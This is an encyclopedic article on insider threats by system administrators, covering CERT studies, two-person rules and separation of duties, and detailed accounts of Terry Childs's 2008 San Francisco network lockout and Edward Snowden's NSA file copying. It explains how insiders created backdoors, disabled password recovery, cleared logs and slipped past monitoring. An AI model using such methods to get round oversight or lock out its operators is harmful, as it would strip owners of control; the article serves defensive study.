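# Cases of administrators seizing control of the systems they administered

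## What administrators can do that other users cannot

A system administrator has the power to configure a computer system and decide who else may use it. Organisations depend on administrators to open accounts for new staff, reset passwords, install software and repair servers. An administrator who turns against the owner can use the same powers to lock the owner out, copy the system's data, or erase the record of these actions. Security specialists treat such cases as part of the wider problem of insider threat, which covers harm by anyone who has, or once had, legitimate access to an organisation's systems. Most insiders can misuse only the access their job gives them, but an administrator can often expand their own access without anyone else's help.

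On most shared systems, a user who wants to open a file must first prove who they are with a password or a physical key. The software matches this proof to an account, then checks the access rules, the settings that determine who may do what. For example, the rules might let payroll clerks read the salary file and let the payroll manager also change it. If a rule allows the request, the software opens the file and adds a line to the audit log, the record of who did what and when.

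A system would soon be useless if nobody could change its accounts, access rules or log settings. People join, leave, change departments and forget their passwords. New files need new rules. Somebody has to decide how much the log records and when to delete old entries, since disks fill up. Some people must therefore have privileged access, meaning access beyond what ordinary users have. The most powerful account is usually a root account, which has unrestricted power over a machine or a cloud service and can override every other account. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) describes an employer that dismissed an administrator and disabled his account immediately, but forgot to close his remote connection and left the root password unchanged. He got back in after business hours and put the system out of action for three days.

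### Four powers

Administrators can use data, change access rules, remove other administrators, and alter or stop the audit log. Treating these four powers separately makes the cases easier to compare.

Ordinary users can read, copy, edit or delete some of the files on a system. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) notes that administrators can do this to every file in their domain. Users can limit that access by encrypting files with keys the administrator does not hold, but a malicious insider with encryption tools could also encrypt the organisation's information and refuse to hand over the key.

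Administrators can change access rules as well as use the access those rules grant. An administrator who isn't allowed to open a salary file, but can edit its access rule, can add their own name, read the file and then restore the rule. They can also create a backdoor account, which belongs to no real member of staff and is unknown to anyone else. Gardner and colleagues describe an IT administrator who created a second account for himself before his employer revoked his access. After his dismissal, he used it to enter a company server several times and deleted two customers' data.

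An administrator can remove other administrators by deleting their accounts or changing their passwords. This makes a lockout possible, in which the owner can no longer administer the system even if it keeps running. Staff may still send email and customers may notice nothing, but nobody loyal to the owner can add a user or change a setting. Reversing the lockout from inside the system requires administrator access, which the owner no longer has.

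Administrators can usually hide what they do, according to Gardner and colleagues, by logging in as other users, editing log files and falsifying monitoring reports. Administrators also build and enforce the measures meant to tie each action to one person, so the guide recommends that several of them do this together. How much an offender can hide depends on where the logs are. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes a subcontractor who administered systems for a government agency and lost the job on a Friday. Over the weekend, the subcontractor got in through an unauthorised account created earlier, disabled a server, changed passwords and cleared the error logs. The agency's systems were down for 12 hours. Investigators still traced the attack because the records of remote dial-in connections had survived.

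The power to change rules probably matters most of the four, since whoever has it can often grant themselves the others.

### The two-person rule and the smallest sufficient group

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve an action or take part in it. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it as dual authorisation in its catalogue of security controls. In the control's text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST asks organisations to consider rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion, and to weigh the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response.

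Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody who performs it also approves it or keeps its records. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4*, which reproduces guidance for US defence contractors, gives the example of a manager who assigns the review of system logs to two different people. Small organisations struggle to do even that. Gardner and colleagues say that separating administrators' duties takes at least two administrators, and that a firm that can afford only one should give its logs to a manager or outside reviewer whom the administrator cannot control. A colleague with the same access can help even without a formal rule. At a company that managed prescription benefits, an administrator who feared redundancy planted a logic bomb, hidden code that does its damage later, which would have wiped data on more than 70 servers. Another administrator found it while investigating a system error.

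Break-glass access is emergency access that an organisation keeps for when normal controls fail or block urgent work. Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) published a design pattern for privileged access in which break-glass access bypasses the normal approval process but requires dual authorisation, full logging and automatic expiry. Without such conditions, one person can get round a two-person rule by declaring an emergency.

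All of this suggests a better question than whether an organisation has a two-person rule. The smallest sufficient group is the fewest people who, acting together, could reach an asset by any route, including by changing the access rules. Take a file under a two-person rule, with one administrator who can edit that rule alone:

- The rule: nobody opens the file without two approvals.
- The administrator changes "two" to "one", approves their own request and opens the file, so the smallest sufficient group is one person.

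The remedy is to protect the rule itself in the same way. A NIST control in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes to whichever system components and system-level information the organisation selects. The weak point is this selection, because if an organisation protects its data but leaves out the access rules, the root password or the backups, fewer people than it thinks are needed to get around the protection.

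An administrator can also reduce the number of people needed to do permanent damage. Keeney and colleagues open their study with an administrator at a defence manufacturer who had built the company's network alone and resented his diminished role. He moved the software that ran the manufacturing processes onto a single server, then intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. He could then destroy the software permanently without the coworker's help. After the company dismissed him for abusing his coworkers, a logic bomb he had planted deleted the last copy. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

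### What studies of insiders have found

That case is one of 49 in the study by Keeney and colleagues, a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The incidents occurred between 1996 and 2002 in US critical infrastructure sectors such as telecommunications, banking and government. In each, the insider's main aim was to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. The researchers found the cases in news and court databases and in the Secret Service's own investigations. They read investigative reports and court records, and interviewed investigators and company representatives. They answered several hundred questions about each case, working backward from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea.

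Eighty-six percent of the offenders held or had held technical posts, and 38% were system administrators. When hired, 57% received administrator access and a further 33% received some lesser privileged access. Yet only 43% still had authorised access when they struck. In 31% of the cases the employer had already disabled the offender's access, and in 26% the offender had left but the employer had never disabled it. (The percentages leave out cases for which the researchers had no information on the question.)

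The typical saboteur in this sample used to have authorised access to the system. A third of the offenders used another person's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had created without authorisation. In 65% of the 26 cases with information on shared passwords, the organisation had not changed them when the employee left. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) re-examined the 30 cases with the fullest files and found that 75% of the insiders had created ways into the system that the organisation did not know about. An organisation can revoke all of a departing administrator's access only if somebody has a complete list of it, and that administrator may be the one who kept the list.

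Most incidents were detected because something broke. Keeney and colleagues report that people outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71% of the incidents. Three-quarters of the offenders tried to hide their identity or their actions, but system logs still helped to identify the culprit in 70% of cases. That 70% may overstate how useful logs are, because the sample could include only incidents that had been discovered.

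CERT's collection had grown to over 1,500 cases when its National Insider Threat Center published the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), and to over 3,000 by 2021. That year, Gardner and colleagues reported that most saboteurs, and more than half of those who stole confidential or proprietary information, had held technical positions.

The nearest recent comparison is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual count of security breaches. Misuse of legitimate privileges made up 3% of breaches in that edition, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. According to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, the new edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, and insiders were involved in 12% of them, down from 18%. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR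 2026* adds that 19% of the insiders were administrators and 75% were ordinary users. Multiplying 12% by 19% puts administrators' involvement at slightly over 2% of breaches, including honest mistakes.

The figures are weak evidence that administrators have become more trustworthy. Verizon's system intrusion category grew from 36% of breaches to 61% over the same three editions, which would reduce the other categories' shares even if their numbers held steady. A count of breaches is also likely to miss a lockout in which no data leaves the organization.

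### What known cases cannot show

Gardner and colleagues describe CERT's collection as holding incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. The statistics in the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) exclude cases that ended in dismissal or an out-of-court settlement, and most of the rest came from federal criminal courts. The institute acknowledged in its 2019 slides that insiders who escaped detection are also missing. These omissions are unlikely to be random, because an administrator with full control of the logs is the offender best placed to avoid detection, and a company that fears bad publicity has reason to settle quietly. Even the recorded cases contain little detail about concealment. Gardner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 50 thefts of intellectual property in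 which only six had clear information on how the insider hid the theft.

In *Insider Threats*, the security writer Bruce Schneier made two further criticisms of the 2005 study. It didn't show how common such attacks are, and because it covered attacks on information systems rather than crimes committed using them, it was bound to find destructive acts and vengeful motives. He was right about the selection. Keeney and colleagues deliberately left cases motivated mainly by money or theft to companion reports. The 86% figure therefore describes saboteurs, not the chance that a given administrator will turn on an employer. Estimating that chance would require counting the administrators who never did.

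The studies also do not show which controls work. Keeney and colleagues recommend the two-person rule and separation of duties for administrators. Their reasoning is sensible, but they had no comparison group of organisations that used these controls and avoided attack. Moore and colleagues admit that they learned far more about what organisations should not do than about what they should do, and that their method does not let them generalise confidently to other cases. Artificial data fills part of the gap for people who build detection software. *Chimera* (2025), a paper on simulating insider attacks, notes that most public datasets, including CERT's own test dataset, are synthetic because real activity logs can be too expensive to collect and label.

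### Five kinds of case

Unlike the percentages, individual cases can show which powers one person held, who noticed, and what it took to get control back. The cases fall into five kinds, though some belong to more than one.

In a lockout, the owner needs the administrator's cooperation or another way to regain access, as San Francisco did when Terry Childs withheld the passwords to the city's network in 2008. When an administrator copies data, the owner keeps full control of the system and may notice nothing, as with the files Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency. Changing passwords doesn't bring the copy back. The same would hold for an AI developer's model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Sabotage, the subject of the 2005 study, destroys or damages what the system holds, so recovery depends largely on whether there are backups that the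 saboteur could not reach.

Cases of disputed authority are harder to classify because two parties each claim the right to administer the same system, and each may call the other the intruder. An audit log can show who removed whose account but not who was entitled to do so.

Someone in authority can order an organisation to give named people privileged access, with no technical intrusion. The organisation's administrators then comply, resign or lose their posts. A two-person rule offers little protection if both people answer to whoever gave the order. In that case, a single official who has never logged in may be able to seize control of the system alone.

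## The San Francisco network lockout, 2008

From 9 to 21 July 2008, the City and County of San Francisco could not administer the main computer network its departments shared. Only Terry Childs, the engineer who had built the network, knew the passwords, and he refused to give them to his managers. The network kept running. A jury convicted Childs of a computer crime in 2010, and he lost his appeal in 2013.

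The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013) summarises the evidence from a six-month trial and is far more precise than the press coverage. In 2008, ABA Journal's *Lawyer Arranges Mayoral Visit with Jailed Engineer, Gets Computers Working* said Childs was accused of forcing a shutdown of the city's computers, but they had never stopped working. CRN's *SF 'Network Hijacker' Has Bail Plea Rejected* dated his arrest to 13 June, but police arrested him on 12 July.

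### How the network worked

Childs joined the city's Department of Telecommunications and Information Services in 2003 as its principal network engineer. Two years later, the department assigned him to set up FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network of Cisco equipment that would replace an older, slower and more expensive system. He had lobbied to do the work himself rather than leave it to Cisco.

FiberWAN had five core routers, devices that choose the path data takes, at its centre. Two secondary sites had two each, and the main data centre at One Market Plaza had only one because the department couldn't yet afford a second. If a core router failed, the others carried its traffic. Each city department also had a device on its own premises that connected it to the core.

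A router follows a configuration, a set of instructions for handling traffic. If the configuration is saved in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, the router can read it again when it restarts. A router with its only configuration in volatile memory, which is erased when the power stops, may work normally for months, but after a power cut it restarts without it. Somebody must then load a copy kept elsewhere. If there is no copy, engineers have to rebuild the configuration, and the disruption can last for days.

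The owner of such a network can normally regain access in several ways if the chief engineer disappears. Another engineer may know the password. Otherwise, somebody can plug a computer into the router's console port, restart the router and use a built-in recovery procedure to set a new password. If the configuration is lost in the process, they can reload a backup.

St Sauver (2008), in *Loss of Network Control Incidents*, a talk to members of the US university network consortium Internet2, used early court filings to explain how San Francisco could be locked out of its routers while physically possessing all of them. He pointed to a single administrator with full access, disabled password recovery, missing backups and the possibility that configurations were held only in volatile memory. Trial evidence later confirmed that they were, and showed that the problem had built up gradually.

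### How Childs gained sole control

At first, all the network engineers could see FiberWAN's configurations, and both Childs and his assistant, the senior engineer Glacier Ybanez, used the administrative password. By July 2006, Richard Robinson, the department's chief operating officer, had received many complaints about outages. He believed undocumented changes to FiberWAN had caused some of the outages. The engineers received a memo reminding them to record every change, which Childs apparently took as an attack on his authority. He threatened to take stress leave if the department outsourced any of the installation work.

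Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment, leaving Childs to work on FiberWAN alone. When he returned in March or April 2007, he found that the passwords had changed and the backup configurations were no longer on a server that other engineers could use. Childs later testified that their manager, Herbert Tong, had told him to remove them from that server so that no unskilled person could modify them. Childs refused to give Ybanez the new password because he feared that Ybanez would reveal it to management under pressure. Ybanez replied that he would, since the codes did not belong to him.

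Childs took control by keeping a new password to himself, not by deleting his colleagues' accounts, the method used in the 2023 attack on the industrial gas company Messer. Before the change, either of two men could administer the network alone, and afterwards only Childs could. One person was enough in both cases, but now nobody could step in if that person refused. A two-person rule would not have solved this if Childs had been one of only two approvers, because it would have given him a veto.

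Tong discovered the problem in May 2007. A department was having trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop, and Tong asked Ybanez to fix it. Ybanez replied that he had no administrative access.

Tong knew this made Childs a single point of failure, but he decided not to confront him. Childs was volatile but experienced and hard-working, and Tong was under pressure to finish the network, which he hoped would take another six to nine months. He feared Childs would retaliate by working more slowly. He also thought Childs wouldn't damage a network that his own reputation depended on. If the department still lacked the password when Childs moved to another project, Tong expected the next administrator to set a new one with the password recovery feature. The plan was reasonable in May 2007, but it relied on a feature Childs could disable.

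The city briefly had something like break-glass access. When Childs took extended time off, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong never needed it, and nobody checked whether the passwords worked. When Childs came back, Tong returned the envelope unopened to prove that nobody had used the passwords to alter the network while he was away.

In December 2007, a power cut at the city's Human Services Agency erased the configuration of the agency's device because Childs had saved it only in volatile memory. He reloaded it, but the agency's information security officer told him that storing it this way was unacceptable. Childs explained that he wanted to stop anyone with physical access to the device from using password recovery to obtain the configuration. He offered to disable password recovery instead, and the officer and Tong agreed.

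Childs soon disabled password recovery on every department's device and left no backup configurations on any of them. St Sauver explained that someone could still reset such a device, but only to its factory settings, and would then need a backup from elsewhere to make it useful again. Childs could not disable password recovery on the core routers, so he erased the configurations in their non-volatile memory. Any restart would now leave the routers blank. Tong knew that Childs wanted to run some configurations in volatile memory and had told him not to, but he did not know that Childs had moved all of them there.

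In February 2008, Tong told Childs to give Ybanez access for a police department project, and Childs refused. Tong asked for the passwords himself, and Childs refused again, saying nobody else was capable of running the network. He also claimed to have copyrighted the configurations. He had applied to register them as his own intellectual property in July 2007 and had updated the application in January 2008. Around the same time, he told Ybanez that the system would erase its configurations if Tong or another manager tried to restart it. Ybanez thought this was crazy, because an ordinary power failure would erase them too.

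By then Tong had changed his mind. The network was nearly complete and Childs was becoming less cooperative, so Tong asked for Cisco's help in regaining access and told Robinson that they had to decide what to do about him. Childs also had reason to fear for his job because staff working on the police network had to pass a criminal background check, and he had felony convictions that he had not fully disclosed when the city hired him. Tong and law enforcement officials had arranged for Ybanez, who had passed the check, to escort him when he worked on that part of the network.

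A fire in March 2008 cut the power at secondary sites, and two core routers went down. Other routers took over their traffic, and Childs apparently restored the lost configurations in person from a laptop. He had asked the department to buy terminal servers, which let an engineer reach a router's console port from another location. The department refused because it considered them unnecessary and insecure. After the fire, he installed his own at both secondary sites and connected them to modems and telephone lines.

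Childs could now repair the core routers from home. He could also enter the network without leaving any record, and nobody else had the passwords to these devices. St Sauver found it hard to say whether the lines were backdoors or sensible emergency access, since engineers need another way in to repair a network that has failed. The answer depends partly on who knew about the lines and could use them, which here was only Childs. Prosecutors brought three charges against him over the modems, but the trial judge dismissed them in August 2009, so the jury considered only the lockout.

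### Discovery and the 9 July meeting

In May 2008, after the department warned staff of possible layoffs, Childs told a coworker that managers could not touch him because he had "the keys to the kingdom". He later testified that he had been joking about his superior skills.

Late on Friday, 20 June, the department's new security manager, Jeana Pieralde, came to the data centre to inventory FiberWAN's devices before a move to new premises. Nobody had told Childs. He ranted at her and photographed her with his phone, and she locked herself in an office and called Robinson, who eventually ordered Childs to leave. Robinson learned only after this confrontation that only Childs had administrative access, though Tong had known for 13 months. Datamation's *Rogue sys admin still haunts San Francisco* quoted the city official Ron Vinson as saying that suspicions arose during an inventory after the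 city hired a new security chief.

Managers decided to reassign Childs. On 7 and 8 July they discussed with the police, the city attorney's office and human resources how to get the passwords from him. They invited a union representative to the meeting where they planned to ask for them, but the representative declined because he thought the department had a right to the information.

On 8 July, Childs disabled the console ports on all five core routers, removing the last way to attempt password recovery. The next morning he changed the password and set the core routers to accept administrators only from one computer, so the password alone was no longer enough to log in. He testified that he did this because he would be working at the Hall of Justice that day and wanted access from there. He may also have expected to lose his post. In IT World Canada's *Interview with Terry Childs juror*,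 juror Jason Chilton said Tong had emailed Childs a week earlier about coming organisational changes.

Childs was at the Hall of Justice on 9 July, connecting the police department to FiberWAN, when a coworker rang to tell him he was losing the job. Soon afterwards, a police official took him to a room where Robinson and a human resources representative were waiting. A speakerphone connected them to the data centre, where Tong, other staff and Cisco engineers were ready to test any password Childs gave.

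Robinson told Childs about the reassignment and asked for the user IDs and passwords. Childs first said he no longer had access, which was untrue. Later he gave passwords he knew were wrong. He also said that the department's management was not qualified to have the real ones, and that no backup configurations existed.

After 40 to 60 minutes, a police inspector, James Ramsey, joined them and warned Childs that refusing to cooperate might break the state's computer crime law. Ramsey could not persuade him either. The department put Childs on leave. Childs handed over his identity card, keys, pager and phone, but left with a city-owned laptop in his backpack. It contained an encrypted disc with the backup configurations, which were the city's quickest way to restore the routers.

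### Twelve days without control

Staff searched Childs's workspace and the locked laboratory where he often worked. They found two padlocked filing cabinets with holes cut in their sides, through which cables ran to working computer equipment. The equipment might have allowed someone outside the building to enter the network. Staff had to keep Childs out of the network, although they couldn't get into it themselves. They disconnected the equipment, and by 11 July they had installed devices to detect intruders.

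Childs told police on 10 July that he would not try to access FiberWAN. He then drove to Nevada with the laptop and the backups, and withdrew almost $10,000 on 11 and 12 July. He later said he needed money and a lawyer for a hearing on his suspension. Police arrested him when he came home on the night of 12 July, and the court set bail at $5 million.

At first, consultants and staff tried only methods that would not interrupt service. The usual procedure for recovering a password required a restart, which would have erased the core configurations, and they could find no backup. FiberWAN reportedly had about 1,100 devices, and St Sauver pointed out that engineers might have to visit each one to reset its password. By 17 July, the city was under growing public pressure and had concluded that the cautious methods would not succeed soon, so it began to try more aggressive ones that risked an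 outage.

The problem became urgent because the data centre was due to lose power on 19 July for maintenance on the building's main supply. Technicians realised that the power cut could wipe out the configurations, causing the network to fail without Childs doing anything further. The department postponed the work.

On 21 July, Childs gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, at a jail meeting arranged by Childs's lawyer, Erin Crane. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A city locked out of its own data network*, Newsom did not tell the police or the District Attorney's office about the visit. Newsom had no technical role, and the choice puzzled some observers. IT World Canada's *San Francisco Mayor convinces Terry Childs to hand over the network passwords* quoted a description of Newsom as "the only person he felt he could trust". Childs testified that the dispute had become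 public and he wanted proof that he had handed over access. The former District Attorney Terence Hallinan told CRN that there was "a certain logic" to the choice, as the mayor was Childs's most senior boss.

The first attempt to log in failed, and CIO reported that the department succeeded only after a clarifying call to Childs. The password worked from only one connection, in room 125 of the Hall of Justice, according to a prosecution filing quoted by St Sauver, and the police department's IT administrator had not known the connection existed. St Sauver thought it sensible to restrict where administrators can log in, but argued that failing to disclose the restriction can shut an owner out as effectively as withholding the password.

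No network service failed between 9 and 21 July. However, the department could not diagnose faults, review the configurations, replace Childs as administrator or make changes for the more than 65 city departments on the network. It also had to postpone connecting two more departments. By the time of the trial, several engineers had administrative access, and a backup was again on a server they could use.

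Recovery work continued until late November. The city paid outside consultants $646,000 to evaluate FiberWAN and valued the staff time spent regaining access at $220,000. An expert testified that rebuilding the configurations would have cost $300,000 if the city had never regained access. Rebuilding might therefore have been cheaper than the recovery, but the $300,000 estimate didn't include the effects of an outage on the departments, and the city would still have wanted to check the network for hidden access.

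### The claim that he was protecting the network

Childs admitted most of the facts at trial, including that he had lied about the passwords and the backups. He testified that he had restricted access because management was too lax about security. Some of his caution made sense, because FiberWAN's configurations were confidential and anyone who obtained them would have learned a great deal about how to attack the city's systems.

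The prosecution argued that Childs was protecting his job. Assistant District Attorney Conrad Del Rosario summed up Childs's message to the city as "You suspend me; the FiberWAN goes down," according to IT World Canada's report of the verdict. Prosecutors said that Childs had not given security reasons either when he made his decisions or at the meeting on 9 July. This was not entirely fair, because he had given one to the Human Services Agency in December 2007. The copyright application is stronger evidence against him. It placed a slightly edited version of the network's design, including the locations of devices that were not publicly known, in the Library of Congress, where the public could inspect it. Childs said he hadn't realised that it would be public.

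His other measures also made the network less secure in some ways. He added dial-in lines that kept no record of their use, and he made the core routers vulnerable to an ordinary power cut, which a security policy should also guard against. Childs may still have sincerely believed in his policy. After the verdict, Del Rosario told ABC7 News that he could not say what had been in Childs's mind. The offence required Childs to know that he was denying a service, whatever his reason.

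Childs also argued that Robinson and the other managers were not qualified to administer the network. A defence expert agreed that giving managers access to network devices is not good practice. But Childs had also refused access to Ybanez, an experienced network engineer who had previously had the password. The California Court of Appeal noted that by 9 July Childs knew he would no longer be the administrator and that nobody would be able to administer the network unless he cooperated.

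The jury found the phrase "authorized user" difficult, according to Chilton, a senior network engineer. The judge's instructions did not define it, and the city had no formal policy on who could receive administrative access. The jurors settled the question with an email from late June. Tong had asked Childs to create accounts on certain routers and switches, and Childs replied with the user IDs and passwords, copying Robinson. These accounts evidently did not give the city control of FiberWAN, but the email made it hard for Childs to claim that Robinson should never see a password.

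The defence had a better argument about the speakerphone. Three experts testified that giving an administrative password over one was unwise, and Childs could not see who was listening. That would justify asking for a safer method, but it doesn't explain the false passwords or the further 12 days of refusal. Chilton said that Childs could have resolved the matter by creating an account for somebody else and letting them remove his own.

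Childs described the case as an employment dispute that the city had made worse by ambushing him. His lawyer Richard Shikman told IT World Canada that "cooler minds could have prevailed". Several jurors had some sympathy. eWeek quoted Chilton as saying "management did everything they possibly could wrong", and that the city would have been guilty too if it had been on trial. He thought the police might have left the matter to the employer if Childs had not gone to Nevada and withdrawn the cash.

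During deliberations, one juror wrote to the judge that the other 11 wanted to convict and that he felt pressured to agree. He also warned that he might be unable to give an impartial verdict if he did not get a longer lunch break. The judge replaced him for revealing the deliberations and threatening to be biased, and the jury convicted Childs that afternoon. The California Court of Appeal rejected Childs's claim that the judge had removed the juror for doubting the evidence.

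Childs received a four-year sentence in August 2010, with two years for the offence and two for causing more than $200,000 in damage, counted as recovery costs. Connolly (2010), in *Childs Sentenced in SF FiberWAN Case, but Bosses Also Bear Blame*, expected him to be free in early 2011 because he had already spent two years in jail.

### Why the law applied to an employee

On appeal, Childs argued that California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, was meant for hackers who break in from outside. The city had given him access, so in his view he could be guilty only of insubordination. He pointed out that no court had ever convicted an employee under the statute for refusing to give an employer a password.

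The California Court of Appeal began with the wording of section 502, which in 2008 listed nine offences. Several of them required access to a computer without permission, but the one Childs had committed covered anyone who knowingly and without permission disrupted computer services or denied them to an authorised user. The judges inferred that the legislature had deliberately left the access requirement out of this offence so that it would include people who abused lawful access.

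The history of the statute supported this reading. The law contains a defence for employees acting within the scope of their employment, which would have little purpose if the law applied only to outsiders. In 1999, the legislature limited the defence to acts "reasonably necessary" to the employee's work assignment. Committee reports from that year described the aim as closing a loophole for disaffected employees who tampered with a company's database.

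Childs relied on an earlier case in which a police officer had used a department computer for searches unrelated to his duties. An appeal court had found that the officer did not break the law, because the department had given him access to the computer. The judges in Childs's case said the earlier case was different because the officer's alleged offence required unpermitted access, which Childs's offence did not. They accepted that the legislature had not meant to make every misuse of a work computer a crime, but they did not consider it routine for an administrator to lock out everyone else.

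They also rejected Childs's claim that there had been no denial of service. He had denied the city several uses of its network, since it could not appoint a new administrator, add departments or monitor the network's integrity.

*Terry Childs*, a set of notes from Loyola University Chicago on the ethics of the case, warned that this reading might make criminals of administrators who make mistakes or insist on better security. Honest mistakes are unlikely to qualify, however, because the offence requires the person to act knowingly. The notes also claimed that the city had gone almost two years without the password and nobody had seemed to mind. The trial evidence puts Childs's sole control at about 15 months, and Tong had asked for the password in February 2008.

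The concern about administrators who resist bad instructions is more serious. An administrator might refuse to reveal a password because the request is unsafe, and a jury would have to decide whether the refusal was reasonably necessary to the job. Childs's position was weaker because the city had just reassigned him. Chilton said the jury reasoned similarly that somebody had to maintain the network after the reassignment, and that letting them do so was part of Childs's duties.

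Childs also invoked the right not to incriminate himself, arguing that the prosecution had used his silence against him. He had spent nine of the 12 days in custody. The court held that the right did not protect the passwords, since the city needed them to run its network rather than to investigate a crime. The court published its decision on employees but not its rulings on self-incrimination, the jury or restitution, so California courts generally cannot rely on the unpublished rulings as precedent.

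### The restitution dispute

In May 2011, the trial court ordered Childs to pay the department $1,485,791. He accepted that he owed $379,861 for the attempts to regain control between 9 and 21 July 2008, but disputed the remaining $1,105,929. The department had spent that money, after it got the passwords back, on a new citywide security system and an investigation into whether Childs could still reach the city's data.

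Childs argued that the city would have paid these costs even if he had handed over the passwords on 9 July and resigned. He said that some of the money had paid for upgrades, and that nobody had shown that he broke into the network after his suspension. The California Court of Appeal held that his crime only had to be a substantial factor in the loss. It said that the department did not have to wait for an intrusion before protecting itself, and noted that crime victims in California can recover the cost of a burglar alarm.

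Childs had a point, because a careful employer would inspect any network after losing its only administrator. But he had made the inspection harder by adding connections that nobody else could list. On 28 August, more than five weeks after he gave up the passwords, the city discovered another device that appeared to provide remote access to FiberWAN. Its login screen carried a message that it was "the personal property of Terry S. Childs". According to the news reports that St Sauver collected, city staff could not log in to it, and in September they were still trying to locate it.

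## Edward Snowden's use of administrator access at the NSA, 2012 to 2013

Edward Snowden, a contractor with privileged access to the US National Security Agency's computer systems, used that access to copy classified files. Much of the access was legitimately his, and he did not lock anyone out of the systems or take them over. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong, and in June newspapers began publishing what he had given to journalists.

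The most detailed official account of Snowden's methods is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a short summary that September and a redacted version of the full review in December. The review is hostile to Snowden, and he and several journalists dispute important parts of it.

### Two jobs in Hawaii

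At the end of March 2012, Snowden moved to Hawaii as a systems administrator for Dell, an NSA contractor. Most staff at the agency's centre there had moved to a new building, but he and other technical workers stayed in the "tunnel", an underground plant built for aircraft assembly in the Second World War. His job included moving large numbers of files between the servers that staff used to share documents.

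In late March 2013, Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. As an analyst in the NSA's Threat Operations Center, which helped defend US military networks, he studied foreign networks and hackers. The new job gave him access to more documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee, but his new desk lacked the kind of workstation he had been using to get files out. So he drove 20 minutes to his old desk after hours and removed the documents from there. He had no work reason to visit the old building, but he could apparently still use his old workstation after changing jobs.

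Background checks had missed warnings about Snowden. He had worked for the CIA from 2006 to 2009, and supervisors at his overseas post had counselled him repeatedly about his behaviour. The NSA checked a shared database of security clearances in March 2009, about three weeks before an adverse entry appeared on his record. The CIA saw the entry in 2010 and refused him access when Dell tried to place him there. A reinvestigation completed in May 2011 found nothing. The investigators had not spoken to his CIA supervisors and had obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

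### How he collected the files

None of the methods the committee describes required advanced computer skills. Snowden began with wget and DownThemAll, two programs that download many files automatically. The NSA made them available to administrators for legitimate work because they work well over slow or unstable connections. He gave the programs lists of addresses on internal networks and sometimes wrote short scripts to produce the lists. For example, if an internal site had numbered pages, a script could collect them all in order. The programs copied whatever was at the listed addresses, without selecting documents about the surveillance of Americans.

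He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, where each person keeps their own files on a shared server. The system allowed this, but his job did not require it. Some of the drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another post, and he looked for personnel files about the decision.

Snowden's administrator access did not cover everything, and the committee says he asked several co-workers for their security credentials to reach information that they could see and he could not. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden had already disputed a similar story in a public question-and-answer session in January 2014, when he denied stealing passwords or tricking an army of colleagues. That denial does not quite rule out borrowing credentials from a few of them.

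When someone uses borrowed credentials, their actions appear in the audit log under the lender's name. They can also satisfy a two-person rule alone if the rule is enforced through accounts.

Snowden may also have used the copied files to seek a better job. In September 2012 he took a test for Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, and the committee says he had already found the test and its answers among the files he had taken. The unit offered him a job at around $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved nearly $120,000. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received NSA archives from Snowden, doubted the story in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, because he understood the test to be for new military recruits and Snowden was a certified engineer with years of experience.

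Snowden mainly used the first of an administrator's four powers, access to data. The published review contains no allegation that he removed other administrators or falsified the audit log. NSA investigators later reconstructed his methods from forensic evidence.

### Why no alarm sounded

Security software can flag unusual network traffic, such as a payroll clerk copying 100,000 files, but this works poorly for someone whose job is to copy files in bulk. The House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden's downloads triggered no alerts because his legitimate work already involved large transfers between servers. A threshold low enough to catch him would presumably have triggered alerts during his ordinary work too. His copying was improper because of its purpose, which traffic monitoring does not measure.

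Snowden had permission to move large amounts of data within the network, but not to take it out. The agency therefore had a better chance of catching him when he removed the data, but an unusual type of workstation helped him at that stage.

NSA Hawaii was switching from "thick clients", ordinary desktop computers with their own processors and disks, to "thin clients", which provide little more than a screen and keyboard for a desktop that runs on a server. The agency had recently bought many thick clients and did not want to waste them, so it used some to display the new server-based desktops. Snowden asked for one of these "thin-on-thick" machines in late August 2012. He needed no special approval because they were common in the office.

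The NSA logged everything users did on a thick client while it was connected to the network. Snowden knew this, according to the committee, and the hybrid arrangement gave him a loophole. The published review redacts most of the explanation of how the loophole worked. The committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about it.

In 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more data than most employees' drives and asked him what he was doing. Snowden described a task that fitted his job. The public version of the review does not record whether the administrator believed him, and it mentions no report to security staff. An unusually full drive has many innocent explanations, unlike the logic bomb that an administrator found while investigating an error at the company that managed prescription benefits. Snowden's colleague could have tested his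 answer only by inspecting the files or asking a manager whether the task existed.

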